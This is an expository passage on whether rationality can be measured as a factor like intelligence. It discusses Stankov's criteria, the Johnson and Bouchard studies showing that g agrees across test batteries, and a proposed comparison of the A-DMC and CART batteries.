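Stankov, who worked with Teovanovic on the study of seven biases, sets three conditions for treating rationality as a construct like intelligence:

- Measures of cognitive biases must be reliable.
- They must correlate with one another strongly enough to define a single factor.
- They must correlate moderately with intelligence.

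He judged that the seven biases met only the first. Their average correlation with one another was only .06, and the study's two factors correlated only .17 on average with fluid intelligence and acquired knowledge.

The last condition, a correlation with intelligence, is the most disputed. Stanovich takes low correlations as a sign that IQ tests miss something important, while Stankov doubts that tasks with such low correlations measure thinking ability at all. Stankov suggests that biases may be a mixture of ability and personality, or narrow skills that matter mainly for business and economic decisions. Burgoyne and colleagues' rationality factor and the CART total both meet the condition, but the CART's correlation with ability is high enough to raise the opposite worry, that it may not be distinct from intelligence.

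Requiring a single factor makes sense only if rationality causes the scores, not if it is a composite of them. Stankov also expects that choosing different biases might change his conclusions, and the Chinese results suggest that testing a different group of people might too.

### Do different batteries find the same factor?

In *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues checked whether different batteries of mental tests lead to the same general factor. They tested 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart, or the twins' relatives and spouses. Over about a week, participants took three batteries of 14, 17 and 11 tests, each developed by different researchers. One emphasised verbal knowledge and reasoning from examples, another emphasised visual patterns, and the third mostly asked for open answers instead of multiple choice. Some tests were similar across batteries,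 but no test appeared in more than one.

Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor from each of the three batteries separately, and the factors correlated at .99, .99 and 1.00. Earlier studies had found similar agreement when they extracted g from the same tests by different methods. That agreement is almost a mathematical certainty when all the tests correlate positively, whereas agreement between different tests is not. The participants' IQs had a standard deviation of 19.8, compared with 15 in the general population, and this wider range of ability may have raised the correlations.

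*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the study with five test batteries and 500 Dutch seamen, who varied less in age and ability than the original participants. The general factors from the batteries correlated at least .95 with each other, except for the factor from a battery of four similar pattern puzzles, whose correlations were as low as .77. *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests* found that general scores from UK Biobank's short, unsupervised tests correlated .83 with scores from well-established tests. Near-perfect agreement therefore seems to require using long, varied batteries and comparing factors, which exclude measurement error, rather than ordinary scores.

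These results show that g is not arbitrary, but they don't show that it is a cause. Two large, varied batteries would also agree if both drew on the same pool of small processes, or on the same executive processes. Kovacs and Conway cite Johnson and colleagues' study as evidence that IQ is a sound index, but deny that g is an ability.

Most research on the A-DMC and the CART has addressed other questions. Parker and colleagues compared two batteries, but both used the same kinds of task. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle analysed the A-DMC together with bias tasks.

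A test like Johnson and colleagues' would give the same people the A-DMC and the CART. Both include framing problems and a measure of overconfidence, so researchers would need to leave those out of one battery. They would also need to give a full IQ battery, because both totals correlate with ability tests (.61 for the A-DMC and .695 for the CART). If the two batteries shared only intelligence, and the ability tests measured it perfectly, the totals would still correlate about .42 (.61 × .695). Only a correlation that remained after controlling for intelligence would be evidence for a rationality factor.
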